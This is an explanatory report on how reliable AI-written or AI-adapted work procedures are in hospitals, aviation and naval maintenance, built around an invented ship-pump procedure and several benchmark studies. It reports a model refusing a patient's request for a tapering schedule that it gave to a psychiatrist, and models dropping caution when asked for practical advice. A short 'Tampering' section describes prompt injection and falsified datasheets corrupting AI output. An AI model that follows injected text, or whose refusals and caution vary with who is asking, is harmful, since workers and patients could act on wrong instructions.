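# Safety and reliability of AI-guided procedures in hospitals, air traffic control and naval shipyards

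## What it means for AI to customise a work procedure

An AI-guided procedure is a task in which an AI system selects, adapts or writes the instructions a worker follows. US government agencies have begun giving AI tools to people whose mistakes can injure or kill: clinicians in veterans' hospitals, air traffic managers, planners in naval shipyards, and the soldiers and sailors who repair equipment. Most of these tools draft text, make predictions or arrange schedules. A smaller number, mainly in military trials, give workers the steps of a job. Customisation goes further by changing the instructions to fit a particular worker, patient, machine or situation, so a worker may receive instructions that nobody has checked.

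In dangerous work, a procedure is an approved sequence of steps, limits and warnings for a task. An organisation keeps it under version control so that anyone can tell which edition is current and who approved it. Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte write in *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide*, a Sandia National Laboratories manual, that such documents keep work consistent and reduce human error. The US Department of Energy's older and more detailed *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1998) lists the parts of a procedure in its chapter *Procedure Organization*, including the revision status, precautions and limitations, prerequisites, and criteria for accepting the result. The department adds that a warning should appear just before the step it concerns, on the same page, and that the user should sign off the prerequisites before going on.

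These rules matter for safety. The guide's chapter *Action Steps with Warnings, Cautions, and Notes* cites an industry study of significant events that attributed a quarter of all human performance events to missing or inadequate warnings and cautions. A warning's position is part of its meaning, and software that splits up and reassembles a procedure can lose that meaning.

### A pump on a ship

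Suppose that a crew has to open a pump which circulates hot fresh water through a ship at about six times atmospheric pressure. (The pump and its procedure are invented.) The procedure is revision 4, it carries the chief engineer's approval, and it has eight steps:

1. Tell the watch officer, and everyone working on the system, that the pump is going out of service.
2. Check the pump's number plate against the work order, and identify the sources of energy: electricity, pressure and heat.
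3. Stop the pump, lock its circuit breaker open, hang a tag on it, and press the start button to confirm that the pump stays dead.
4. Shut, lock and tag the suction valve and the discharge valve.
5. Open the vent, then the drain, and let the casing empty.
6. Wait until the casing is below 40 °C.
7. Check that the pressure gauge reads zero and that nothing more runs from the drain. Hold point: a supervisor repeats the check and signs before anyone touches a bolt.
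8. Warning: trapped hot water can scald. Stand clear, loosen the bolts on the far side first, then lift the cover.

The first three steps, which are to notify the people affected, identify the energy and shut the machine down, follow the opening of a model procedure for shipyards from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. OSHA's guidance page, *Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tags-plus)*, describes accidental start-up during servicing as a particular danger of shipyard work. A rule in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, also requires shipyard employers to establish a written programme and written procedures for controlling hazardous energy.

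A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, here the hot water under pressure behind the cover. A safeguard is a person, device or rule that stops an error from becoming harm, here the lock on the breaker, the gauge and the supervisor at step 7. A hold point is a step beyond which work may not proceed until an authorised person has checked it. Bad advice can cause two sorts of error. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the advice said to do it, as when the crew opens the drain before shutting the valves because the instructions reversed those steps. An error of omission is failing to do something necessary because the advice left it out.

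A procedure can lack a necessary step even if no AI has changed it. Suppose that a yard fitted a bypass line around the discharge valve last year and nobody updated revision 4. A crew that follows all of step 4 now leaves an open path for hot water back into the casing, and only the check at step 7 protects them from being scalded. The case for tailoring is that it can add the missing step. Blankenship (2026), in *ARMORY improves maintainer knowledge sharing and readiness*, describes the same problem among Air Force maintainers, who may have a general procedure from a technical order but an aircraft that has been modified.

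### Four degrees of involvement, and a separate question of authority

As an AI system does more of the work of producing an instruction, less of the result has been approved by anyone.

| What the AI does | On the pump job | What a person has approved |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the approved text | The crew asks how to open the pump and gets revision 4, word for word | The whole text |
| Selects among approved procedures | The ship has one procedure for motor-driven pumps and one for steam-driven pumps, and the AI picks | Both texts, but not the choice |
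| Adapts a procedure | The AI adds a step to shut the new bypass valve | The original, but not the change |
| Writes a new procedure | The pump is a new model with no procedure, and the AI composes one from the maker's manual and drawings | At most, the source documents |

In practice the categories overlap, mostly at the top of the table. A tool that finds the right page and summarises it has already adapted it, because a summary leaves things out, possibly including the warning before step 8.

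How much an AI customises a procedure is separate from how much authority its output carries. A worker may ignore advice but must follow an instruction. An AI could write an entirely new pump procedure and offer it to an experienced engineer as a suggestion, or it could only retrieve revision 4 of an existing procedure, which the crew must follow exactly.

In military maintenance, advice and orders can get mixed together. The Naval Safety Command's *MECH VOL71 NO1*, a safety magazine, treats maintenance manuals as governing instructions and traces mishaps to ignorance or wilful disregard of them. A chatbot's own answers are only advice, but any manual text it quotes is an order, so a sailor reading that text on a tablet has to know whether the chatbot has changed it.

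### How a language model produces an instruction

Most of the newer tools rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to a request. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished. This process does not check whether a sentence is true. A false sentence that uses the right vocabulary can be as probable as a true one, and just as fluent. Engineers call this kind of false output a hallucination.

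*Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024), an Idaho National Laboratory study of nuclear plant paperwork, gives a typical example of an AI error. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a compact Microsoft model, whether a tripped breaker fell under an industry reporting guide, and told it not to make assumptions. The model expanded the abbreviation URI, without qualification, as "Unavailability Reporting and Investigation", but in the guide it stands for "Unreliability Index". The model was small and is now two years old, so the example doesn't measure how often current systems err, but it shows how a model can put an official-sounding phrase in place of the correct one.

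The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the approved documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the worker's question the same way, then ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the question. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software sends the question and the best-matching passages to the LLM, which composes an answer from those passages.

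Retrieval helps a good deal, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The search looks for similar text, so it can confuse the procedure for a steam-driven pump with the very similar one for a motor-driven pump. The LLM also still writes the answer, and can add steps that aren't in the document it retrieved. When Al Rashdan and colleagues asked a retrieval tool stocked with nuclear plant procedures how to replace a car's brake rotor, it replied that its document on pump motors didn't cover this, then gave general steps anyway. The researchers rightly took the disclaimer as a good sign. But the list of steps, which looked complete, went from loosening the wheel nuts to removing the wheel without mentioning that the car must be jacked up and supported.

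Claims that retrieval solves the problem therefore call for some caution. *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance*, by US Navy lieutenants Greenbaum and Freschi, proposes a small model for nuclear-powered ships that would draft the isolations and repair steps for a noisy coolant pump. It says that retrieval would remove the danger of hallucination, but the title of the paper it cites for this claims only that retrieval reduces it. The lieutenants' safer suggestion is to show each cited manual in a window beside the answer so the technician can compare the two.

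### What agencies use now

The best-known civilian and shipyard deployments differ considerably from the pump job. Chatbots in veterans' hospitals write new text, such as draft notes, so they are at the fourth degree for writing. Clinicians may change or discard the drafts. SMART, the Federal Aviation Administration's planning tool, produces advice on traffic flow rather than the steps of a task, and traffic managers may decline it. ShipOS, the Navy's shipyard software, gives managers a view of schedules, supplies and costs, according to DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven*. It therefore ranks very low on the first scale and counts as advice on the second.

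Many maintenance tools are indirect in this way. *AI tool to support Fleet Air Arm engineers in maintaining frontline aircraft* (Royal Navy, 2026) describes Motherlode, a British application that identifies helicopter components likely to fail. *Navy Lieutenant Recognized for Innovative AI Maintenance Tool 'LOOKOUT AI'* (Mercer, 2026) describes LOOKOUT AI, which ranks a ship's outstanding repairs by urgency. These tools might move the pump up the list of repairs but would not provide instructions for opening it.

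Step-by-step guidance is less common, but several US pilot projects from 2025 and 2026 provide it. The furthest along is the Army's Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM). *CECOM ILSC transforms in contact to support the Army* (Abuhantash, Armstead and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original concept, in which a soldier whose generator will not start describes the symptoms and gets troubleshooting instructions and repair steps. By the summer of 2026, AIAM offered guidance in five workflows, including operation, troubleshooting and routine inspection (Chmielewski, 2026, *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers*). If the tool cannot resolve a fault, a human expert takes over remotely with the full history of the case, and travels to the unit if remote help fails. The developers are also building a combat mode, Battleshort, that skips the AI and goes directly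 to the expert.

AIAM's developers reduced the AI's involvement, moving it from writing towards retrieving. They first paired an AI with a manual and let soldiers ask questions, which produced a lot of hallucinations, an Army colonel told Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*. After several attempts they confined the AI to navigating the digitised manuals and pulling text directly from them. Chmielewski writes that human oversight keeps the tool "100 percent accurate", but that is the developer's own claim, and the article reports no test of it. Text copied exactly from a manual can still be wrong, and the same article describes a dashboard that collects errors and omissions in the manuals AIAM draws on, some of which are decades old.

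It is hard to judge how widely soldiers depend on AIAM. Chmielewski (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26* that the Army declared it live and opened it to the other armed services in March. In October, Lawrence still described it as a pilot, with 200 to 250 manuals digitised out of thousands and feedback from about 4,000 users. The U.S. Army's *AIAM well underway with capabilities on full display* reports that one division has fully integrated it.

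A second Army chatbot, Ask Chief, answers questions about repair instructions using a store of more than 26,000 manuals, according to the July 2026 announcement *New Sustainment Readiness and Maintenance AI Expert* (Vohra, Roland and Lovato). The Navy's retrieval-based "sidekick" for radar maintenance is a pilot project, according to *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (Fox, 2026).

The Air Force's trial comes closest to changing the form of a procedure. In June 2026 a maintenance squadron in Washington state tried COACH, a tablet program that draws on several technical orders to arrange the steps of a task in sequence and shows the reference, cautions, warnings and special tools. The test task was inspecting, raising and lowering an aircraft maintenance stand. Nicasio-Aguero reports in *62d MXS AGE tests maintenance optimization project* that an Air Force manager called the work "extremely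 early".

COACH came out of DARPA's *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance* programme, which aimed to build an assistant that would see and hear what a worker does and correct mistakes on the spot. Early prototypes were tested on making pour-over coffee and a microwaved mug cake. Evaluators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that the prototypes had mixed success at spotting users' errors, and that no error was caught by every system.

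AIAM and COACH adapt their guidance to the machine, the fault or the task. Published accounts don't describe either system rewriting the steps to suit a worker's skill or experience, so tailoring to the individual is still mostly a future possibility.

### Why agencies want them

AFCEA's *Two Tools Ensure Readiness and Enhance Resiliency Within the Navy* reports that the commander of US naval surface forces counted about 6,500 unfilled posts at sea in early 2026, or some 42 per ship. Army medical repair shops have seasoned experts close to retirement and expect future units to be cut off on remote islands, according to DVIDS's *Army medical maintenance facilities modernize with AI, telemaintenance to support future fight*. COACH's programme manager gives the example of a job that someone else must do because the specialist has gone home sick. Such shortages of staff and expertise are a strong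 reason for having the tool, but they also create the situation in which its user is least likely to recognise a wrong step.

Delay is another problem. Greenbaum and Freschi, drawing on their own service, say that the quality-control package for a single pump repair takes several hours to prepare, and the work authorisations and safety tags take several more. DefenseScoop notes that ShipOS was introduced when some of the Navy's most important programmes were seriously delayed.

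Al Rashdan and colleagues estimated that AI could save civilian nuclear plants $14.5 million per reactor unit per year. More than half of the savings would come from planning, the phase in which staff assemble the work package. The largest savings depended on using AI to review, generate and structure documents, and in 2024 the researchers judged these functions not yet ready to deploy.

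## How an AI-written instruction can be wrong

Suppose the crew asks an AI system how to open the pump and gets back eight numbered steps with a warning near the end. The answer looks like a procedure, and most of it may be right, but it can still be wrong in six main ways.

| Kind of error | On the pump job | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented step or value, which no source document supports | The answer lets the crew go on once the casing is below 60 °C, when the real limit is 40 °C | The approved procedure |
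| A missing step or warning, which the job needs | The answer leaves out the warning about trapped hot water | The approved procedure, or long experience |
| A wrong order | The crew opens the drain before shutting the valves | The text itself, if the reader understands the pump |
| A correct instruction for the wrong equipment or patient | The answer is the approved procedure for the steam-driven pump | The number plate on the pump |
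| An outdated source | The answer repeats revision 4 exactly, so it doesn't mention the new bypass line | A look at the pipework |
| An instruction that should have been "stop and ask" | The gauge sticks well above zero, which the procedure doesn't cover, and the answer is to wait for the casing to cool | The gauge, and knowledge of what the procedure covers |

Most of these faults lead the crew to make an error of commission. A missing step leads to an error of omission, and an outdated source can cause either kind, since the current edition may have added or removed a step. Real answers often have several faults at once. For example, the brake-rotor answer in the Idaho study lacked a step and should have been a refusal.

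Steps in the wrong order are the only error that a reader can reliably detect from the text alone. An invented value is noticeable if it is absurd, but not if it is plausible, such as 60 °C instead of 40 °C. A missing step can't be noticed from the text alone. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) calls omission an outstanding problem because the only way to check for it is to compare the output with the source material by hand.

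Even that comparison doesn't reveal the error about the bypass line, because the answer matches revision 4 and revision 4 is wrong about the ship. An answer taken from the steam-driven pump's procedure is just as hard to fault from the documents alone, since the citation is genuine and every sentence is true of that pump. Someone has to go to the pump and read its number plate to find the mistake.

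### Where the errors come from

Some errors arise because an LLM fills gaps with what is usual in its training text, which may not be true of a particular machine. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, tested LLMs on emergency procedures for two light aircraft and found the same mistaken reasons recurring across models. These were plausible as general knowledge but conflicted with the handbook for the specific aircraft.

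The software around a model can also cut an answer short. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a test of medical advice, capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.2 returned 86 blank answers, 85 of which had used all 2,048 tokens, and several of Claude Opus's answers stopped mid-sentence. A cut is easier to miss when a pump procedure ends neatly after step 7, without its scald warning, than when the answer is blank.

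The retrieved documents are a second source of error. A search can return the wrong procedure or an old edition, which the model will then summarise accurately. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that reliance on outdated information may appear only in real use, so tests before deployment can miss it. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering and found that most studies worked from a fixed description of the system. Real safety files, however, have to change with every new requirement, software update and complaint from the field.

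An instruction can also be wrong because the system never receives some facts about the situation. Gangopadhyay and colleagues point out that safety knowledge about a medical device is often private, product-specific and absent from public training data. Even complete knowledge of the device wouldn't be enough, because the harm from a fault in, for example, an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein at a set rate, depends on the patient's sensitivity, the clinical setting and how rushed the nurse is.

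A system can also identify the fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging LLM advice in industrial plants, lists ways this can happen: the action may conflict with a procedure, exceed the authority that the operator has, or rest on invalid evidence. On the ship, an AI might be right that the pump has a worn bearing and wrong to recommend opening it today, because the standby pump is already in pieces. (The framework is at an early stage and covers two plants, and its developers don't claim that it is ready for deployment.)

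The last cause of error is the request, because the answer can depend on who is asking. One of Gringras's cases concerns a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked for a schedule for tapering off the drug, Claude Opus refused in all five graded answers, though it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, all five answers contained a schedule.

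The refusal is defensible because ten days is too short for a safe taper, a point also made in the benchmark's own model answer. But omissions were worse in the patient's version for all five models that Gringras could compare, by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 according to a second AI grader whose marks physicians had checked. The two versions of each case also differed in wording and in some clinical details, so the doctor's title may not be the cause, and Gringras built the scenarios to provoke this conflict. The result still matters for any tool that tailors instructions to the worker, because a novice and an expert describe the same fault in different words, and the novice could get the less complete answer.

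Asking a model what to do can also make it less careful. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models business statistics that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. The models withheld a causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when prompted for practical advice. This is a single-author working paper about business decisions, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to maintenance. Workers do make similar requests, though, such as "How do I get this cover off?", which assumes that the cover should come off.

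### Tampering

An attacker can also make an AI system fail by altering what it reads. The simplest method is to falsify a fact, such as by changing 40 °C to 60 °C in a digital manual. Another method is prompt injection, which hides instructions to the AI in a web page, database or other material it will process. Bengio and colleagues consider such attacks particularly hard to defend against because neither the user nor the developer controls the content.

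*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) applies this to suppliers' datasheets. Companies have begun to use LLMs to turn technical documents into safety classifications and maintenance plans, so a supplier's text can directly influence both. Approved procedures have some protection because a named person signs each revision, but a datasheet that arrives by email may have no protection.

A tool that copies its source word for word, as the Army's AIAM aims to do, will also copy a falsified limit. False inputs from the job, such as a doctored sensor reading or a typing mistake, cause similar errors. As with an outdated source, the crew gets an answer that agrees with everything the AI was given but is wrong about the pump.

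### What tests have measured

Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three LLMs write 450 short programs for construction safety calculations, such as scaffold loads and trench supports. Of these, 384 ran without crashing, but 174 of those (45.3%) got the federal safety rules wrong. Uddin calls this percentage the silent failure rate, because the user sees a working program and no error message. A typical failure would be a scaffold calculator that uses a safety factor of 2 where the rules require 4.

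That number is for faulty calculators, not faulty written procedures. The rates were 56.3% for GPT-4o-Mini, 35.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models that are now old. Another LLM graded the results, and the two people who checked a fifth of its grades were software developers.

Uddin also reports that the models invented missing values in 64.7% of programs when the request imitated a safety manager, and in 87.3% when it imitated a construction worker. This result is much weaker than it looks, because the models were largely following their standing instructions, which required them to fill in "realistic test variables" for any missing information. The simulated workers were also designed to leave information out. The experiment does show that a line in a tool's instructions, which the worker never sees, can cause the tool to invent missing facts.

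*DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tests AI advisers on maintenance flowcharts, a task closer to the pump job. It turns 50 of a manufacturer's diagnostic flowcharts, covering faults in equipment such as conveyor belts and robots, into 1,676 conversations between an operator and an AI adviser. The ten models tested were given the whole flowchart, so a failed search couldn't cause errors. In half the conversations, the operator at some point reports something the flowchart doesn't cover.

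The researchers treat a flowchart as a set of steps, *V*, joined by arrows, each labelled with the observation that permits the move. If the operator's report matches no arrow leading out of the current step, no step in *V* is a correct answer, and the model should redirect the operator, ask a question or call for help. If the model names a step anyway, it has either fabricated one that is not in *V* or made an error the researchers call forced mapping, in which the step is in *V* but nothing the operator reported gives a reason to take it.

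Fabrication was rare, at 2.2% to 8.6% of these off-procedure turns. Forced mapping, in which the model gives a real step when none matches, ranged from 15.7% to 67.4%, even though the prompt told the models to abstain in that case. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest fabrication rate but still forced a real step on the operator 43.1% of the time. Checking that a step exists in the manual would not catch any of these forced-mapping errors. Giving a model the approved procedure mostly stops it from inventing steps, but the most common error is then a real step given at the wrong time.

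When the operator stayed within the flowchart, the models chose the right next step 70.1% to 85.0% of the time. Most of the models tested were small or older. An LLM graded the off-procedure answers, and it disagreed with human graders mostly about whether an answer was a forced mapping or a proper refusal, so the individual rates for those answers are approximate.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gave newer models a harder test in medicine. Its 100 cases, each with ten variants, were built from real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians scored every plausible action in a case from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action that scored 7 or more counts as an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three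 physicians rated it so.

The revised version, with tests run in May and June 2026, covers 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The share of omissions was similar, at 76.6%, in an earlier version of the study that tested 31 LLMs.

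Part of that share is due to the automatic grader, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge was very strict and often scored an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect the AI to cover. Most of the cases were low-urgency outpatient problems, and the researchers warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm to real patients.

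Models do make errors of commission, recommending something they should not. In one of the study's examples, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 correctly recommended holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. Its plan was wrong despite being fluent and detailed, with monitoring intervals and a rule for when to abandon the attempt.

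Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system they tested. This counts in favour of medical AI, since patients wait a long time for specialists. Doing nothing is safer in some other jobs. On the ship, leaving the pump shut until the chief engineer arrives usually only causes a delay, so a wrong instruction there has to be compared with a much safer alternative.

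Yuan and colleagues built a simulated cockpit from the handbooks of a Cessna and a Piper and set 73 tasks, such as restarting an engine in flight. The model reads instruments and operates controls such as the fuel pump, but doesn't fly the aircraft. It succeeds only if it reaches every goal and never breaks any of the task's safety rules. Twelve models each attempted every task three times.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the weakest in 12.3%. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 66.6% achieved the critical result but left some other requirement unmet, such as the final setting of a control. Only 1.2% finished the task but broke a safety rule while doing it.

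Models also made errors inconsistently, leaving out steps in one run that they had performed in another run of the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times on 39 of the 73 tasks. On the other 34, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs, a figure calculated from the published rates. An agency that sees an AI-written procedure work once therefore learns rather little about whether it will work the next time.

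A deployed tool might do better than the models did in this test, because they had no access to the handbook or any checklist. The test measures what models know and how consistently they apply it, which is what a worker relies on when using a chatbot that has no documents to consult.

### Do better models remove the problem?

Some kinds of error should keep becoming less common as models improve, including invented values, wrong orders and forgotten steps, which are all partly failures of knowledge or attention. Bengio and colleagues find that hallucinations and many other failures have generally become less likely since early 2025. In the cockpit test, the larger model did better in both pairs of sibling models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro succeeded in 46.1% of runs against 29.2% for V4 Flash, and the two Qwen3.5 models scored 18.7% and 12.3%. In the medical test, omissions made up a larger share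 of severe errors in the weaker systems.

Newer models don't always do better than older ones. GLM-5.2 scored 45.7% on the cockpit tasks, compared with 53.0% for its predecessor GLM-5.1, though with 73 tasks that gap could be chance. On the maintenance flowcharts, Llama 3.3 had a lower rate of forced mapping than both of the newer Llama 4 models, and a much lower rate than one of them. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical fields require, and the later cockpit results are consistent with that.

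Other errors don't depend on how capable the model is. Suppose two ships have the same pump and the same revision 4, and their crews ask the same question, but only one ship has the bypass line. The AI receives identical information from both, so it has no basis for giving them different answers. Listing only the valves in revision 4 would be wrong on the ship with the bypass line, and adding a bypass valve would be wrong on the other. Chance variation in an LLM's output may produce two different answers, but the difference won't depend on the pipework. The same problem arises with an allergy that nobody recorded, a manual that the maker has quietly replaced, or a number that someone has plausibly falsified.

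A more capable model can get the missing fact from another source, such as a photograph or an up-to-date drawing, or its instructions can have the crew trace the pipes before they open anything. Better information seems to help. In Wu and colleagues' study, the four clinical retrieval tools had the lowest error rates and, as a group, beat the four best general-purpose LLMs, although these tools also have carefully designed instructions, which may explain some of their lead.

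Whether a model asks when it should depends on both its ability and how its makers and users direct it. In Okumura's experiment, a one-sentence follow-up request to reconsider from the perspective of cause and effect restored caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently detect the problem but hadn't mentioned it because the user had asked for advice. Designers may therefore be able to fix much of this without a better model. However, the models in the flowchart test often failed to follow an instruction to abstain, which was one of several they had been given. That test didn't include any of the leading models of 2026, so it is still unknown how much more often they would stop and ask.

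## Tailored instructions compared with standard procedures

A tailored instruction can contain any error that a standard one can, and it also departs from a text that somebody has checked. How much that departure matters depends on what the check established. Validating a procedure means confirming that workers who follow it can do the job correctly and safely. The validation applies only to one text, used on particular equipment under stated conditions. Revision 4 of the pump procedure was valid for the pump and pipework that the ship had when the chief engineer signed it. After the yard fitted the bypass line, the same text was no longer valid.

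Validating a procedure takes a lot of work even when its steps stay the same. *Computer-Based Procedures for Field Activities* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Bly, 2014) describes how Idaho National Laboratory turned a paper procedure for testing backup air compressors at the Catawba nuclear station into an interactive one that was meant to keep the same logic and intent. The researchers mapped the procedure's logic, and plant staff compared the map with the paper version. Three operators, a procedure writer and an instructor then carried out five walkdowns beside the compressors. They found seven things to improve, including that the current step was hard to pick out in bright sunlight and that the software gave too weak a signal when someone scanned the wrong component. The team fixed six of the seven that week.

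### Five changes to the pump procedure

A modified procedure is still validated if the reasons for trusting the original still hold. Many steps exist to make a later step safe. For example, shutting the valves at step 4 makes it safe to open the drain at step 5. A person or AI who changes the procedure has to know about these connections, which the text rarely explains.

A mistranslation can be dangerous, even though a translation is supposed to change no step. If step 8 is translated as "remove the bolts" instead of "loosen the bolts", the crew will take the bolts out while hot water may still be pressing on the cover. Someone who knows both languages and the job has to compare the two texts. Once that person has approved the translation, it is as good as the original.

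Adding a picture can cause mistakes in a similar way. Suppose the AI adds a photograph of a sister ship's pump, which has its discharge valve on the left, unlike this ship's. A worker might shut the left valve without reading its number. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), an analysis of operating events, found that layout problems were the most common contributors and were closely associated with mistakes in navigation and in carrying out steps. The evidence is limited because suitable events are rare, but it is a reason to think that a procedure's appearance can affect how accurately people follow it.

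Hiding steps from an expert is riskier. An experienced engineer may not need a reminder to press the start button after locking the breaker, but hiding that step leaves the procedure as safe as before only if she still presses it. Hiding steps also disrupts the numbering. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Bly (2013), in *Computer-Based Procedures for Field Workers*, thought that a jump from step 1 to step 5 would confuse people. They also rejected renumbering, because a number would no longer identify one action, a particular problem if the worker had to switch to a paper copy. Instead, they removed the numbers from the screen and kept an identifier for each step in the background. On the ship, if the software hid one early step and renumbered the rest, "we've finished step 6" could mean either that the casing had cooled or that the crew had passed the hold point.

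Some steps can be reordered safely. For example, the crew could check the number plate before telling the watch officer. But letting the casing cool before draining it would unintentionally remove a safeguard, even though the change looks sensible and perhaps even like an improvement where the drain empties into a cramped space. A casing that stays hot after draining is a sign that a valve is leaking hot water back in, and in the new order the crew would take the temperature too early to notice. Step 7 would probably still catch the leak.

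Changing a pressure limit always requires a new engineering judgement. Suppose this ship's gauge tends to stick slightly above zero, and the AI changes step 7 to accept any reading below 0.3 bar. An actual pressure of 0.3 bar would push on a cover 30 cm across with a force of about 2,100 newtons (30,000 pascals times 0.071 square metres), roughly the weight of 215 kg. No comparison with revision 4 could justify the new limit, and the right response is to replace the gauge.

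### Why organisations standardise, and why workers want something else

A standard procedure lets colleagues know what to expect of each other. In *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring (2011) warned that a supervisor watching several procedures at different levels of detail could become confused. Someone taking over from a colleague would have to learn the state of the plant through a display the colleague had customised. They were also concerned that crews might stop calling out their steps to one another when each member can see everything on a screen. Crews using paper do this, and it gives a second person the chance to notice a mistake. These warnings come from a review of research and industry experience, so they identify plausible problems but do not show how often they happen.

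Standard text also lets instructors drill the same steps that trainees will later follow on the job. After an accident, an investigator can retrieve the revision then in use and see what instructions the crew had, whereas a tailored instruction may have existed only on a screen. Software can keep a better record than paper, including who completed each step and when, but only if someone designs it to. *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, a July 2026 conference paper by Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, concludes that auditors need a static, readable copy of what the worker saw and did. They planned to produce this copy as a PDF in their project at an Idaho National Laboratory reactor test facility.

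The case for tailoring starts from the difference between work as written and work as done, which arises because procedure writers can't foresee every condition and workers adapt to what they find. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Hill (2018) explain in *Human performance benefits gained by dynamic instructions compared to smart PDFs* that a paper procedure can't change with plant conditions, so its writers have to cover many scenarios and the worker has to search a bulky document for the parts that currently apply. The document may still lack something the job needs, so the worker also carries drawings, handover sheets and other procedures. A worker who finds most of a document irrelevant is naturally tempted to skip parts of it.

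People also need different amounts of detail. An apprentice may need to know which way the breaker handle turns and why to loosen the far bolts first. The same explanation can hinder an expert, who has to read it and fit it to what she already knows. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, as people gain knowledge. The research is mostly about learning, so it applies only loosely to someone carrying out a procedure, but it suggests that no single level of detail will suit everybody.

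### Evidence from nuclear plants

Nuclear power offers the closest precedent, because workers there do almost everything by procedure and engineers have studied computer-based procedures for decades. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) divides these systems into three types in its standard 1786, which Gertman and colleagues summarised from a draft. Type 1 systems display the procedure with links for navigating it. Type 2 systems add live plant data to the steps and can evaluate their logic, for instance by checking whether a condition for continuing is met. Type 3 systems can also send commands to equipment and, when the operator asks, evaluate a predefined sequence of steps. IEEE (2026) approved a new edition in February that changed the document from a guide to a recommended practice.

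The types in that draft are levels of automation for steps that people have written beforehand, so they don't cover software that composes its own steps. Even the simpler kinds have spread slowly. Ulrich and colleagues report that one US commercial nuclear plant uses a digital procedure, but they give no source. In 2026, Idaho National Laboratory still listed a specification for Type 2 procedures among its next steps.

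INL's trials tested context-sensitive procedures for people working out in the plant. The worker answers questions about the conditions, and the software then shows the steps that apply. For example, an instruction beginning "If starting pump A, then" becomes a question about which pump the worker wants to start. The software tailors the steps to the situation using fixed rules, without AI. In three of the trials, every participant did a task once with paper and once with the software, and about half started with paper.

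| Participants | Task | Errors with paper | Errors with software | Average time with paper | Average time with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 plant staff, mostly technicians | Disconnecting a circuit breaker | 0 | 0 | 5 min 32 s | 7 min 27 s |
| 9 field operators and a training manager | Starting a cold water system | 13 | 1 | 20 min 31 s | 28 min 44 s |
| 14 operators and technicians | Filling a portable tank | 95 | 48 | 16 min 4 s | 16 min 3 s |

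Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2013), in *Computer–Based Procedures for Nuclear Power Plant Field Workers*, report the breaker and cold-water trials in detail. The breaker task was too easy to produce any errors. In the cold-water trial, participants had to simulate part of the job because a valve was faulty. When they used the software, which warned them if they scanned the wrong equipment, they made more slips that they corrected and fewer that they did not.

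In the tank trial, the software roughly halved the number of errors, but with only 14 people this could be chance. Oxstrand and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.08, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the software had no effect. That value is consistent with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the software's favour. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.16.

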